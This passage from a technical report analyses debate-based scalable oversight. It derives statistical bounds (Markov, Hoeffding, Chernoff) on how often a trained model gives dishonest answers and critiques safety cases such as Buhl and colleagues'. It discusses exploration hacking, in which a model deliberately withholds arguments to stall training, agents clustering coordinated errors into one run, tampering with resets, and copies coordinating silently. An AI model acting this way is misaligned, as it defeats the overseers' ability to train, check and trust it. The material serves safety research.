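q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each pass. One failed check sets the score to zero and rejects the claim. The organiser accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, or 20 for a target of δ = 5%. If the claim is false, the chance of a pass is at most q̄, so the score can't rise on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The review's soundness error is therefore at most 5%, even if the organiser chooses when to stop. If such reviews accept 90% of a model's claims, at most 0.10/0.95 = 10.5% of the claims are false.

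The bound on each check must hold after every possible dialogue. Suppose a false claim passes half of the checks on average because the model steers half of its conversations towards questions it can always answer and fails at once in the others. The claim then passes five checks half of the time, whereas a 50% bound after every dialogue would limit this to at most 1 time in 32. To let people follow up on suspicious answers, Zhang and colleagues propose using a random check from the original list with a fixed probability in each round and counting only that probability in the bound.

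More checks protect against false claims but also give a true claim more chances to fail. The table applies their formulas to a 5% target and a model that always answers adequately. The matrix test is a standard one in which a wrong product passes at most half the time.

| Type of check | Person's accuracy per check | Passes needed | A true claim is accepted at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 50 requirements at random | 99.9% | 149 | 86% of the time |
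| One of 50 requirements at random | 95% | 157 | 0.03% of the time |
| Random test of a matrix product | 95% | 5 | 77% of the time |
| The same test, used in half of the rounds at random | 95% | 12 | 54% of the time |

The organiser would do better to check all 50 of the schedule's requirements once. Random checks save work only if a false claim fails a large share of the possible checks, as with the matrix product.

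Zhang and colleagues tried the method only with a second language model as the verifier, on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. No people took part, so these tests don't show what value of c a human reviewer would reach.

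## From an average to single questions: Markov's inequality and how loose it is

Most of the limits so far apply to the average over a pool of questions, but a user usually cares about one question or one long run of many actions. Markov's inequality converts a limit on an average into a limit on individual cases. It holds no matter how the errors are related, so its limit can be far above the true figure.

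### The inequality and its proof

Suppose a quantity is never negative and its average is a. Markov's inequality says that it can be t or more in at most a share a/t of cases. The proof takes two lines:

1. Cases at t or above add at least t times their share to the average, and the other cases add at least zero.
2. The average a is therefore at least t times that share, and dividing by t gives the limit.

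The limit is exact when every case is either 0 or t.

Alice's loss on a question is the reward she gives up there by not using her best policy. If her average loss is α, she loses t or more on at most a fraction α/t of the questions. For example, with an average loss of 0.03, she can lose 0.3 or more on at most 10% of them. The uniform-gap inequality for debate uses the same reasoning, with t set to the payoff gap Δ.

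This use of Markov's inequality fails if some losses are negative, which can happen because the policy that is best on average may not be best on every question. In prover-estimator debate, for example, Alice can gain by lying about a number whose factors only she knows. Suppose her trained policy earns 0.3 less than her best policy on 20% of questions and 0.0375 more on the rest. Her average loss is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03, so Markov's inequality would limit the share of questions on which she loses 0.3 to 10%, half the actual share. The theorem for that protocol avoids the problem by comparing only average rewards.

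### Answers that change between attempts

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and dishonestly on the next. The dishonest fraction is then the model's chance of answering dishonestly, averaged over all questions.

If that average is 1%, the model lies at least 10% of the time on at most 10% of the questions, at least half the time on at most 2%, and every time on at most 1%.

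Two models that both lie 1% of the time on average can behave very differently. One might lie 1% of the time on every question, while the other always lies on 1% of the questions and never on the rest. If a user asks each yes-or-no question three times and takes the majority answer, the first model's error rate falls to 0.03%, but the second model's stays at 1%.

Majority voting can even raise the error rate. If a model lies slightly more than half the time on just under 2% of the questions, and never on the rest, it lies about 1% of the time on average. The majority of a large number of attempts would be wrong on nearly all of those questions, so voting would almost double the error rate. Markov's inequality shows that voting can't raise it beyond about double, because a large majority vote is wrong only on questions where the model lies at least about half the time.

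### Errors within one run

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run and 1% of its actions are wrong on average. It averages 10 errors per run, so by Markov's inequality at most 10/50 = 20% of runs contain 50 or more errors. If every action had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of 50 or more errors would be only about 10⁻¹⁹.

The 20% bound is exact if one run in five has 50 errors and the other four have none, which still averages 10 errors per run. This could happen if a fifth of the runs used a dataset that the agent always misreads, and each misreading spoiled 50 actions.

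Even modest clustering matters. In the next table, errors come in batches because one mistaken assumption spoils several actions. Each batch has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, so the overall error rate is always 1%.

| Actions that go wrong together | Chance of 50 or more errors in a run |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 5 | 0.004% |
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 25 | 6% |
| 50 | 18% |

Someone who knows only the error rate can't tell which row applies.

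### When the payoff gap differs between questions

The uniform-gap inequality divides the players' shortfalls by the smallest gap in the pool. A few questions with tiny gaps can therefore make it useless, even if lying is very costly on all the others. A threshold gives a better limit. For any t, Alice's dishonest answers fall into two groups:

- Questions with a gap below t make up a share P(gap < t) of the pool, so they can't add more than that to the dishonest fraction.
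- Each dishonest answer on the remaining questions loses at least t, so these answers make up at most a share (α₁ + α₂)/t of the pool.

Together these give

γ ≤ P(gap < t) + (α₁ + α₂)/t

This holds for every t, so trainers can use whichever value gives the lowest limit.

Suppose the gaps are spread evenly between 0.01 and 1, and the two shortfalls total 0.005. Dividing 0.005 by the smallest gap limits the share of dishonest answers to 50%. With a threshold of t = 0.07, about 6.1% of questions have a gap below the threshold and 0.005/0.07 is about 7.1%, so the limit is about 13%. No other threshold gives a noticeably lower limit.

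In the true worst case, Alice lies on about 9% of questions. She can lie most often for a given shortfall by choosing the questions with the smallest gaps, here those with a gap below 0.1. These make up 9.1% of the pool and have an average gap of 0.055, so lying on all of them produces the whole shortfall of 0.005. The threshold formula gives a higher figure because it counts lies below the threshold as adding nothing to the shortfall and every other lie as adding only t.

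| Total shortfall | Limit from the smallest gap | Limit from the best threshold | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no limit | 44% | 31% |
| 0.005 | 50% | 13% | 9.1% |
| 0.0005 | 5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.00005 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Cutting the shortfall from 0.05 to 0.005 reduces the worst case by a factor of only about 3.4. The worst case falls almost in proportion to the shortfall only when the shortfall is so small that Alice can lie on little more than the questions with the smallest gaps.

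In debate, the gap also depends on how many times Alice has to split her claim. Under Li and colleagues' rules with ρ = 4, the guaranteed gap is 1/4 after one split and 1/1,024 after five. Suppose a fifth of the questions need one split, a fifth need two, and so on up to five. With a total shortfall of 0.005, Alice could lie on 61% of the questions: all those that need three or more splits and a few that need two. The best threshold gives an upper bound of 68%, while dividing the shortfall by the smallest gap gives more than 100%, which is no limit at all. In the worst case, the lies fall on the questions with the longest arguments, which people are least able to check without the model.

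Learning theorists use the same argument to study how often a classifier differs from the best possible one. In their version, the gap is the difference in probability between the best label and the next best, and the shortfall is the classifier's *excess error*, meaning how much more often it is wrong than the best classifier.

The proof of a lemma in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) contains a sharper form of the threshold formula, with P(gap < t) replaced by its average over all thresholds from 0 to t. In the example with evenly spread gaps, setting t = 0.1 gives 4.1% + 5% = 9.1%, which equals the worst case. This form is therefore tight for trainers who know how the gaps are distributed.

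The whole distribution of gaps is usually unknown, so theorists make an assumption about its lower end. Under the *Tsybakov noise condition*, the share of questions with a gap of at most t is no more than B × tᵐ, for some constants B and m. The limit on disagreement with the best classifier is then proportional to the excess error raised to the power m/(m + 1). If m = 1, as when gaps are spread evenly down to zero, the limit is proportional to the square root of the excess error, so cutting the excess error a hundredfold reduces the limit only tenfold. If m is large, small gaps are so rare that the limit is almost proportional to the excess error.

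*Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) uses the condition to prove that a classifier with low excess error rarely disagrees with the best one. This gives a tighter statistical estimate from a Bernstein inequality, which improves when the variance is small.

The Tsybakov condition counts every question with a small gap, including those the model answers correctly. *Beyond Tsybakov* (Mohri and Zhong, 2025) replaces it with a weaker condition that counts only questions where the model's answer differs from the best one, and recovers the same powers of the excess error. In debate, questions with tiny gaps would then do no harm if Alice is honest on them. But the condition must hold for every model in the set under study, so trainers would have to know that training can't produce an Alice who lies on those questions, which is close to what they are trying to establish.

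### From calibration to an error rate

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies Markov's inequality to an alternative to debate. Two language models start with different answers to a question, one of them correct. In each round, both models read the other's argument, look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after a fixed number of rounds, and a weaker judge then gives the final answer. In the debates used for comparison, each model must defend its first answer throughout.

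Their proof that this works better than debate for a weak judge relies on the models being well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, and suppose the model chooses that answer whenever p is at least 1/2. The calibration loss is the squared difference between p and an outcome that is either 0 or 1. Their paper uses β for the average loss, but this report uses L because β already stands for systematic judge error.

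1. When the model is wrong, p should differ from the outcome by at least 1/2, so the loss should be at least 1/4.
2. By Markov's inequality, the model is then wrong at most L/(1/4) = 4L of the time.
3. Adding the limits for the two models gives 8L, so both finish with the correct answer at least 1 − 8L of the time.

The last step makes no assumption about whether the models err together. If they always did, 4L would be enough for both.

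The outcome is defined as 1 if the model chose the correct answer and 0 if it didn't, so the calibration loss compares p, the probability the model gives the correct answer, with the model's own choice. A model that is certain of the wrong answer and chooses it has p = 0 and an outcome of 0, so its loss is zero even though it is wrong every time. As written, the proof limits only how often a model acts against its own stated belief. The argument does work if the loss is (1 − p)², which compares the model's belief with the truth, because a model that gives the correct answer a probability below 1/2 then has a loss above 1/4.

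The measured losses are also too large for the limit to be useful. Jiang and colleagues tested four models, in two pairs, on 620 questions from three difficult benchmarks. They asked the models how confident they were and converted "high", "medium" and "low" to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They report the losses separately for four kinds of move, such as keeping a correct answer or abandoning it. Weighting these by how often each move occurred gives an average loss between 0.24 and 0.27.

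| Model | Average calibration loss | Limit on errors (4L) | Moves that ended on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 110% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 103% | 47% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.27 | 106% | 42% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.24 | 97% | 37% |

For comparison, a model that always reported 50% would have a loss of 0.25. With these figures, 1 − 8L is negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two models ever agree on the truth. Better models could lower the loss, but not below 0.0625 on the same confidence scale, because 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are all at least 0.25 away from an outcome of 0 or 1. So 8L would still be at least 50%.

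The losses on wrong answers were between 0.41 and 0.55. This suggests that the experiment scored each model's confidence in its chosen answer against the truth, which is closer to what the proof needs than the written definition is.

The experimental results don't depend on the theorem. Judges were right 62.1% of the time after the models tried to resolve their disagreement, compared with 49.2% after a debate, and trying to resolve the disagreement gave better results in 10 of the 12 test conditions. But the experiments involved no training against the judge, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They write that a fundamentally dishonest model would leave both methods similarly vulnerable. In the tests of judge behaviour, GPT-4o-mini accepted the models' shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it offered almost no protection when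 they agreed on a wrong one.

### What a tighter limit costs

Markov's inequality uses only the average, so trainers who know more about how errors are distributed can get a tighter upper limit. The table uses the earlier example of an agent that takes 1,000 actions per run and makes 10 errors on average.

| What trainers know besides the average | Inequality | Limit on the chance of 50 or more errors |
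|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Markov | 20% |
| The standard deviation across runs is 20 errors | Cantelli | 20% |
| The standard deviation across runs is 10 errors | Cantelli | 5.9% |
| The standard deviation across runs is 3.1 errors | Cantelli | 0.6% |
| Actions err independently, and each adds at most one error | Hoeffding | 4.1% |
| Actions err independently, each with a 1% chance | Chernoff | about 10⁻¹⁸ |

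**Variance.** Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, says that a quantity with standard deviation σ exceeds its average by c or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + c²). Here c is 40. A standard deviation of 20 gives no improvement over Markov's inequality, because that is the standard deviation in Markov's worst case, where one run in five has 50 errors.

To use this, trainers need the true standard deviation, but a sample of runs can badly underestimate it. Suppose the agent gets every action wrong in 1 run in 1,000. Such runs add only one error to the average but about 1,000 to the variance, which raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32. A test of 300 runs has about a 74% chance of including no such run.

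**Bounded loss.** Knowing that each action can add at most one error doesn't improve Markov's limit by itself, because the worst case already meets that condition. It helps when the actions also err independently. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a limit of 4.1% without using the fact that errors are rare. The Chernoff bound uses that fact and gives a limit many orders of magnitude lower.

The Chernoff bound holds even without independence, as long as the chance of an error on each action stays at or below 1% whatever happened earlier in the run. An average error rate of 1% doesn't guarantee this. If the agent adopts a false assumption at action 100 and builds on it, its chance of error may be far above 1% from then on.

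Buhl and colleagues use repetition in their debate safety case, where an AI agent does research in a closed datacentre and sends out a paper. They would train a "checker" version of the model to assess such papers, hold several debates on each paper, and use the paper only if it is judged true in every debate.

If every false paper has a 10% chance of passing a debate and the debates are independent, a false paper passes five debates in a row 1 time in 100,000. But if 10% is only an average, one false paper in ten might always pass while the rest never do. Repeating the debate wouldn't catch any of the papers that always pass, so the overall rate would stay at 10%.

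### Guaranteeing every question

Sometimes a developer wants to show that the model answers every question in a pool honestly, not just most of them. Suppose there are N equally likely questions, the model always gives the same answer to each, and the gap is at least Δ on all of them. Each dishonest answer then accounts for at least Δ/N of the combined shortfall. If the combined shortfall is below Δ/N, the model gives no dishonest answers. If it is Δ/N or more, there may be one, and the average doesn't show which question it is on.

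With a gap of 0.60 and a million questions, the two shortfalls must total less than 6 × 10⁻⁷. With the gap of 1/1,024 that Li and colleagues guarantee for five splits at ρ = 4, they must total less than about 10⁻⁹. If answers vary between attempts, keeping the chance of lying at or below 1% on every question requires a stricter limit, a combined shortfall of at most 0.01 × Δ/N.

More generally, to rule out a lie on a question that comes up with probability p, the combined shortfall must be below pΔ. If a question never comes up in training, no shortfall, however small, can rule out a lie on it.

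The factor N appears because trainers know only the average. Measuring the shortfalls on a single question would remove the factor, as in the per-question threshold for Li and colleagues' protocol, but trainers would need a separate measurement for every question they wanted a guarantee for.

### From an error rate to harm

Buhl and colleagues don't try to guarantee every action. They argue that an agent that is wrong on a small share of actions can't do serious damage if damage takes many bad actions. Their argument has three numbers:

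- ε′ is the limit on the agent's error rate near equilibrium. It comes from a debate theorem and assumes that training reached that equilibrium, which exploration hacking could prevent.
- ε is a somewhat higher limit on the error rate during deployment, when the questions may differ from those in training.
- Z is the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome.

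The gap between ε′ and ε depends on how soon the trainers update the agent after its tasks change. Suppose ε′ is 1%, and a new kind of task makes the agent fail on 20 actions before the first update. In a run of 1,000 actions, this raises the error rate to about 3%.

To show that the agent can't take Z bad actions in one run, Buhl and colleagues propose calculating the expected number of bad actions from the number of actions, n, and probability distributions for the error rate. An expected number alone gives only Markov's limit:

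P(Z or more bad actions) ≤ nε/Z

With n = 1,000 and Z = 50, the formula gives 20% for ε = 1%, as in the earlier example, and 60% for ε = 3%. For ε = 5%, the figure in the worked example of prover-estimator debate, it gives 100%, which guarantees nothing.

Since Z can't be larger than n, the formula never gives a limit below ε. Even if sabotage required every action in a run to be bad, an agent with a 5% error rate could take only bad actions in one run out of twenty and none in the others.

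Treating errors as independent doesn't fit the rest of the safety case. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about the remaining errors, including that they may form a coordinated plan, and an agent with such a plan would put its errors in the same run. The appropriate probability for their setting is therefore 20%, not the 10⁻¹⁹ that independence would give, unless something besides the error rate prevents the errors from occurring in the same run.

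They suggest the true situation may be better, since people may be less likely to misjudge severe errors than minor ones, which would leave mostly harmless errors. This is plausible for mistakes that look bad to a reviewer, but less reassuring when an agent chooses errors because reviewers miss them.

The number of runs also matters. In the example, the agent works for 12 hours at a time, which allows up to 730 runs a year. Summed over all of them, Markov's bound guarantees that the chance of a harmful run in a year is below 1% only if ε is below about 7 × 10⁻⁷, or one error in roughly 1.5 million actions. This assumes that harm requires 50 bad actions within one run. If bad actions could add up across runs, even an error rate of 0.01% would produce an expected 73 bad actions in a year, more than the 50 needed for harm.

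Buhl and colleagues reset the agent and the datacentre after every run to prevent this. They warn that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same underlying system. Z can also change if continued training makes the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do the same damage. They also leave open what should count as one action, which affects n, ε and Z.

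### Low stakes and total harm

The safety case depends on the setting being *low-stakes*, a term that Buhl and colleagues take from Paul Christiano, who defined it in 2021. A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. More precisely, h × k must be small compared with everything at stake, where h (ρ in Buhl and colleagues' notation) is the most harm a single decision can cause compared with a better one, and k is the number of decisions made before the trainers can update the model.

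For example, if a bad decision costs at most $1,000 and the model makes 100 decisions between updates, h × k is $100,000, which is low-stakes for a company worth billions. Deciding whether to launch a product that could bankrupt the company is not low-stakes, because the damage would be done before any update.

Buhl and colleagues also give a version of their claim that adds up harm instead of counting bad actions. Over T decisions, the total harm compared with an aligned system is at most

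O(hk√T + hε′T)

where O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. The term hk√T is the cost of adapting to new kinds of decisions. It grows more slowly than T, so its average per decision shrinks over time. The term hε′T is the cost of the errors that remain at equilibrium, and it grows in proportion to T.

The next table uses h = $1,000, k = 100 and ε′ = 5%, and sets the missing constant to 1.

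| Decisions | Cost of adapting | Cost of remaining errors | Average limit per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10 million | $0.5 million | no better than the $1,000 maximum |
| 1 million | $100 million | $50 million | $150 |
| 100 million | $1 billion | $5 billion | $60 |

As the number of decisions grows, the average falls toward hε′ = $50 but never below it. A longer deployment therefore makes up for slow adaptation, but only a better equilibrium reduces the remaining errors. The adapting term is also less certain for real models, because online learning theory proves limits of this form for convex losses, and a neural network's loss is not convex.

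A limit on total harm doesn't determine how the harm is spread. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) makes this point about *regret*, the total reward a learning algorithm loses compared with the best policy. In medicine, the same regret could come from a few severe complications or many minor side effects.

They also prove that a limit on regret doesn't imply any finite limit on the number of mistakes, even if the regret grows slowly. Suppose an algorithm's regret after T decisions is √T. By Markov's inequality, at most √T/0.1 of its decisions can lose 0.1 or more. This allows up to 10,000 such decisions in the first million and 100,000 in the first 100 million, so the permitted share falls from 1% to 0.1% while the permitted number keeps growing. The low-stakes condition makes this tolerable by capping the harm from each decision. Without the cap, one bad decision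 could be a disaster.

Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, called Uniform-PAC. With high probability, it limits the number of mistakes of every size at once, so an algorithm that has it eventually stops making mistakes above any chosen size. They give such an algorithm for problems with a finite number of states and actions, but it learns from the true rewards, which trainers who need debate don't have.

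## Measuring the inputs: what training runs can and cannot certify

To apply the limits on dishonest answers, trainers have to measure the players' shortfalls, the payoff gap and the judge's errors on real models. They can estimate the gap and the judge's errors on questions with known answers. They can't measure a player's shortfall directly, because it compares the player with the best policy available, and nobody knows what that policy is.

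### What a fresh opponent shows

One way to estimate Bob's shortfall is to freeze Alice and train a new Bob against her. Any drop in her payoff is a lower bound on the old Bob's shortfall, because an even better Bob might lower it further. Limiting the share of dishonest answers requires an upper bound on the shortfall, which this test can't provide.

In the invented game where Alice answers 10% of questions dishonestly, each player's shortfall is 0.03. Suppose a new Bob finds some of the flaws the old one missed and lowers Alice's payoff from 0.87 to 0.85, while a new Alice, trained against the frozen old Bob, raises it from 0.87 to 0.89. The trainers would put both shortfalls at 0.02 and calculate a limit of 0.04/0.60 = 6.7%, which is below the true 10%. The test can prove that training stopped short of an equilibrium, but not that it reached one.

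*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a less demanding check of this kind. The researchers matched saved copies of each player against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Against a fixed Bob, later copies of Alice won more often until about 40% of the way through training, while Bob's improvement faded after about 25%. The researchers saw no clear cycling, in which each player keeps undoing the other's progress. This suggests that both players had stopped improving, but the check can't distinguish whether Bob was stuck or had nothing left to learn.

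### Exploration hacking

A model may also get stuck on purpose, which is the exploration hacking mentioned earlier. If Bob knows an argument that would expose Alice but never uses it, training can't reinforce it. The reward levels off as it would at an equilibrium, but the shortfall stays as large as the reward Bob is passing up.

Buhl and colleagues therefore make their safety case depend on *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up much reward. They list six early ideas for getting one:

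- Train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best. The improvement gives a lower limit on what the debating model should be able to find with more training.
- Use interpretability tools to estimate whether training levelled off because of an equilibrium or because of a failure to explore.
- Look for structure in the model's weights which suggests that some extra training data would change the reward unusually strongly.
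- Build models that hack exploration deliberately and find out which training methods overcome it.
- Keep training Bob while Alice stays frozen, and check whether her reward drops.

The last idea repeats the fresh-opponent test, which exploration hacking weakens further. If the new Bob is a copy of the same model and avoids the same arguments, Alice's reward won't drop. The trusted model avoids this problem, but it is presumably weaker, so it may miss arguments that the debating model could find.

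Buhl and colleagues expect that a guarantee will need new methods for examining a model's internals, and they call the lack of one a major gap in their argument. They still prefer this problem to detecting a scheming model, because passing up reward has a clear meaning and scheming is hard to define. The guarantee is useful only if the reward is sound, since more exploration against a bad reward finds more ways to exploit it.

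They also describe their focus on exploration hacking as mostly a hunch. Training might instead settle in a poor local optimum. Their evidence that training can find an equilibrium in a reasonable time covers only games small enough to write out as a table, and a debate between language models is too large for that.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports an experiment that bears on this indirectly. The researchers instructed Alice to give wrong final answers. Her accuracy started much lower than that of an Alice with ordinary instructions, but training brought it to about the same peak. By late in training she ignored the instruction and solved the problems. The researchers call this a mild stress test, and it doesn't rule out exploration hacking. Training could correct this Alice because she sometimes answered correctly and got more reward when she did, but a model that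 hacks exploration would make sure it never answered correctly.

### Reading success off the payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that trainers using prover-estimator debate can tell from Alice's expected payoff whether training has succeeded. The limit derived earlier from that payoff has no term for Alice's shortfall, so trainers can apply it without knowing her best policy.

The bound includes a term for Bob's shortfall. With ρ = 4 and five splits, the target is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, the payoff of an honest Alice. If Bob's shortfall is also 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, an Alice who answers every question dishonestly can earn the full target. A payoff well above the target proves that Bob is making mistakes, since a good Bob would never allow it. A payoff at the target doesn't show that training has succeeded unless trainers already know that Bob is good.

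The rules of Li and colleagues allow a better reading, although they don't propose it themselves. A program can play Bob's part, so Bob has no shortfall. A dishonest answer then loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever Alice's policy, so her overall loss rate is at least γ/ρ^d. Turned around, this gives

γ ≤ (Alice's loss rate) × ρ^d

Every quantity on the right-hand side is known or measurable. With ρ = 4 and five splits, a 5% limit requires a loss rate below about 1 in 20,000. About 61,000 debates without a loss would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is this low.

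This reading depends on a nearly perfect judge. If the judge wrongly rejects one honest claim in a thousand, an honest Alice loses one debate in a thousand and the limit is 102%. If the judge reliably accepts some false claims, Alice's loss rate can be zero even if she is often wrong.

### How many debates a check takes

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of debates needed to estimate an average payoff. If payoffs lie in a range of width R, then to get within t of the true average with 95% confidence takes at most

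n = R² × ln(40) / (2t²)

debates. Halving t quadruples n. The table applies this formula to the shortfalls that earlier sections required for a 5% limit.

| Game | Shortfall for a 5% limit | Debates needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented game, gap 0.60 | 0.015 | 8,200 |
| Doubly-efficient debate, gap 0.20 | 0.005 | 74,000 |
| Li and colleagues' protocol, ρ = 4, five splits | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 billion |
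| Prover-estimator debate, ρ = 4, five splits | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 trillion |

Each debate in the last row ends with a human judgement, so 1.2 trillion debates would require about 150 judgements for every person on Earth. Simulated judges could make most of these judgements if they copied people accurately enough.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for payoffs that vary as much as their range permits. If their standard deviation were 0.1, about 4.5 billion debates would be enough. If nearly every debate had the same payoff and the shortfall came entirely from rare debates that yielded one full final reward, about 1.2 million debates with none of those rare cases would be enough. These figures apply only to comparing two known policies. No number of debates between the same two players would reveal a better policy that neither has tried.

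Repeating each debate reduces the number of judgements needed. Under Li and colleagues' rules, with up to 4,714 runs per question, a shortfall of 0.025 is enough for a 5% limit. Detecting a shortfall of that size takes about 3,000 questions, or at most 14 million judgements instead of 3.1 billion.

Testing a model on labelled questions is a much easier way to bound its error rate. If a model were wrong on 5% of a pool, it would answer 59 randomly drawn questions correctly only 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8% of the time. So 59 labelled questions without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. This test requires no theorem, estimate of the shortfall or assumption about the judge.

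### Why the labels are missing

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that if labels existed, trainers would use them as the reward and wouldn't need an AI judge. Its examples of tasks without labels include open-ended research, summaries of very long documents, and questions that involve trade-offs between values.

Still, a developer might pay experts to settle 59 difficult questions. Buhl and colleagues have in mind research tasks that would each take a person 5 to 15 days, so redoing 59 of them would take 295 to 885 working days, which a large company could afford.

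Expert checks have limits besides cost. Experts who share the judge's blind spots would approve the same wrong answers. If the model finds research ideas that people wouldn't, redoing the task by hand doesn't show whether its answer was right. Each later version of the model would need a new check, because further training can change its answers. An error rate of 5% may also be far too high. The agent in the earlier example, which works all year, had to make fewer than 7 errors in 10 million actions, and showing this by sampling would take about 4.3 million labelled actions with no errors.

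Labels from another field don't solve the problem either, because a model's error rate on mathematics, for example, doesn't bound its error rate on research plans. Labelled mathematics is more useful for studying how judges and debaters behave under training, and most of the experiments below use labels this way.

### How fast the shortfall falls in theory

Learning theory can give an upper bound on the shortfall without anyone knowing the best policy. The bound uses regret, which here means the reward that the best fixed policy would have earned over a whole training run minus what the player actually earned. Suppose Alice's regret averages r₁ per round, Bob's averages r₂, and Alice's average payoff during training was u. Let the "average Alice" be a player who draws one of Alice's past policies at random for each debate, and define the average Bob in the same way.

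1. No fixed policy would have earned Alice more than u + r₁ against the average Bob.
2. No fixed policy for Bob would have held the average Alice below u − r₂.
3. The shortfalls of the two average players add up to the distance between the best result Alice could get and the worst that Bob could impose. That distance is at most r₁ + r₂.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, studied how fast regret can fall when the players' moves are pieces of text. With N possible responses, total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √(T ln N), so average regret falls as 1/√T. The logarithm matters because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit responses. For responses of that length, if the constant of proportionality is 1, reaching an average regret of 0.015 takes about 3.1 million rounds, and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ takes about 1.2 trillion.

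This rate comes from a method called follow the perturbed leader. In each round, a player adds random noise to the record of past rewards and plays whichever response would have done best on the altered record. The algorithm needs an oracle, a subroutine that always finds that best response. The noise is necessary because, if the oracle can only work from the unaltered record, regret of order √N is unavoidable in general. For 1,000-bit responses, √N is 2⁵⁰⁰.

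Trainers would have to use a language model and its training process as the oracle. A model that avoids certain arguments or can't find them doesn't return the best response, so the regret rate depends on the assumption that an exploration guarantee is supposed to prove. The result also describes the average of all the policies used in training, while developers normally release one late version.

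The mathematical setting is also narrower than real training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* points out that in Chen and colleagues' model the payoffs are fixed and the debaters never have to work out what convinces the judge. In its own model, the Proposer and the Responder see only the verdict in each round. They know a list of possible judging rules but not which one the judge follows.

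In that model, the number of mistakes is at most the Proposer's regret plus the Responder's regret. If the Proposer gives the right answer and defends it so well that no reply could win, the round has no mistake and the Responder's loss doesn't count as regret. In every other round, one player loses, and that loss counts as regret. This bound is the general inequality for debate with a payoff gap of 1.

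Trainers can count losses but not irrefutable rounds, because recognising one requires knowing the judge's rule. Losses alone can badly understate how often the Proposer is wrong. In the paper's main example, the Proposer loses at most 1.5 rounds on average over the whole run, yet is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average. In a run of 10,000 rounds, that is an average of at least 2,500 mistakes. The Responder in this example always backs the Proposer's answer, true or false, which doesn't hurt its score when players are scored by their worst-case losses.

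In another example, opposed players can be wrong in half of all rounds even when they minimise their worst-case regret, whereas two players who cooperate to discover the judge's rule make at most one mistake. The paper suggests that training debaters to cooperate deserves more study, although cooperation removes the incentive to expose a dishonest opponent.

Faulty verdicts raise the limit more here than in the earlier results, where a systematic error rate of β adds β to the limit. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best non-random learner can't avoid when every verdict is correct. For some sets of judging rules, k faulty verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to kd. A randomised strategy limits the expected number to 16kd. With d = 5 and 10 faulty verdicts in 10,000 rounds, the limit is 800 mistakes, or 8% of rounds, although only 0.1% of verdicts were wrong. A learner who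 sees the answer labels instead of verdicts does much better, because its error rate approaches the rate of faulty labels as the run gets longer. Both debate results assume that the players cooperate.

### Measuring the payoff gap

Early experiments measured judge accuracy without training the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran nine tasks with 128 questions each. Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory covers only debaters that have finished training on the judge's verdicts, which theirs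 had not.

Judge accuracy also cannot replace the payoff gap between telling the truth and lying, which the bounds require. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a judge who believes whatever the model says. Current models usually choose the right answer, so this judge would be right over 90% of the time on the paper's arithmetic questions. But a lie would earn as much as the truth, so the payoff gap would be zero.

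One proposed alternative is the *agent score difference*, which is the score an agent receives when arguing for the correct answer minus the score it receives when arguing for a wrong one. Each score depends on how strongly the judge comes to believe the answer being defended. With logarithmic scores, if the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing it defended, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing that defended, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29.

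The reported results use a version based on the Brier rule. Its squared terms cancel, leaving twice the difference between the two probabilities. Half of the reported score is therefore an estimate of the payoff gap in a game where Alice's payoff is the judge's probability for her answer.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Estimated average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37–1.42 | 0.68–0.71 |
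| Judge alone, no arguments | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28–0.37 | 0.14–0.18 |

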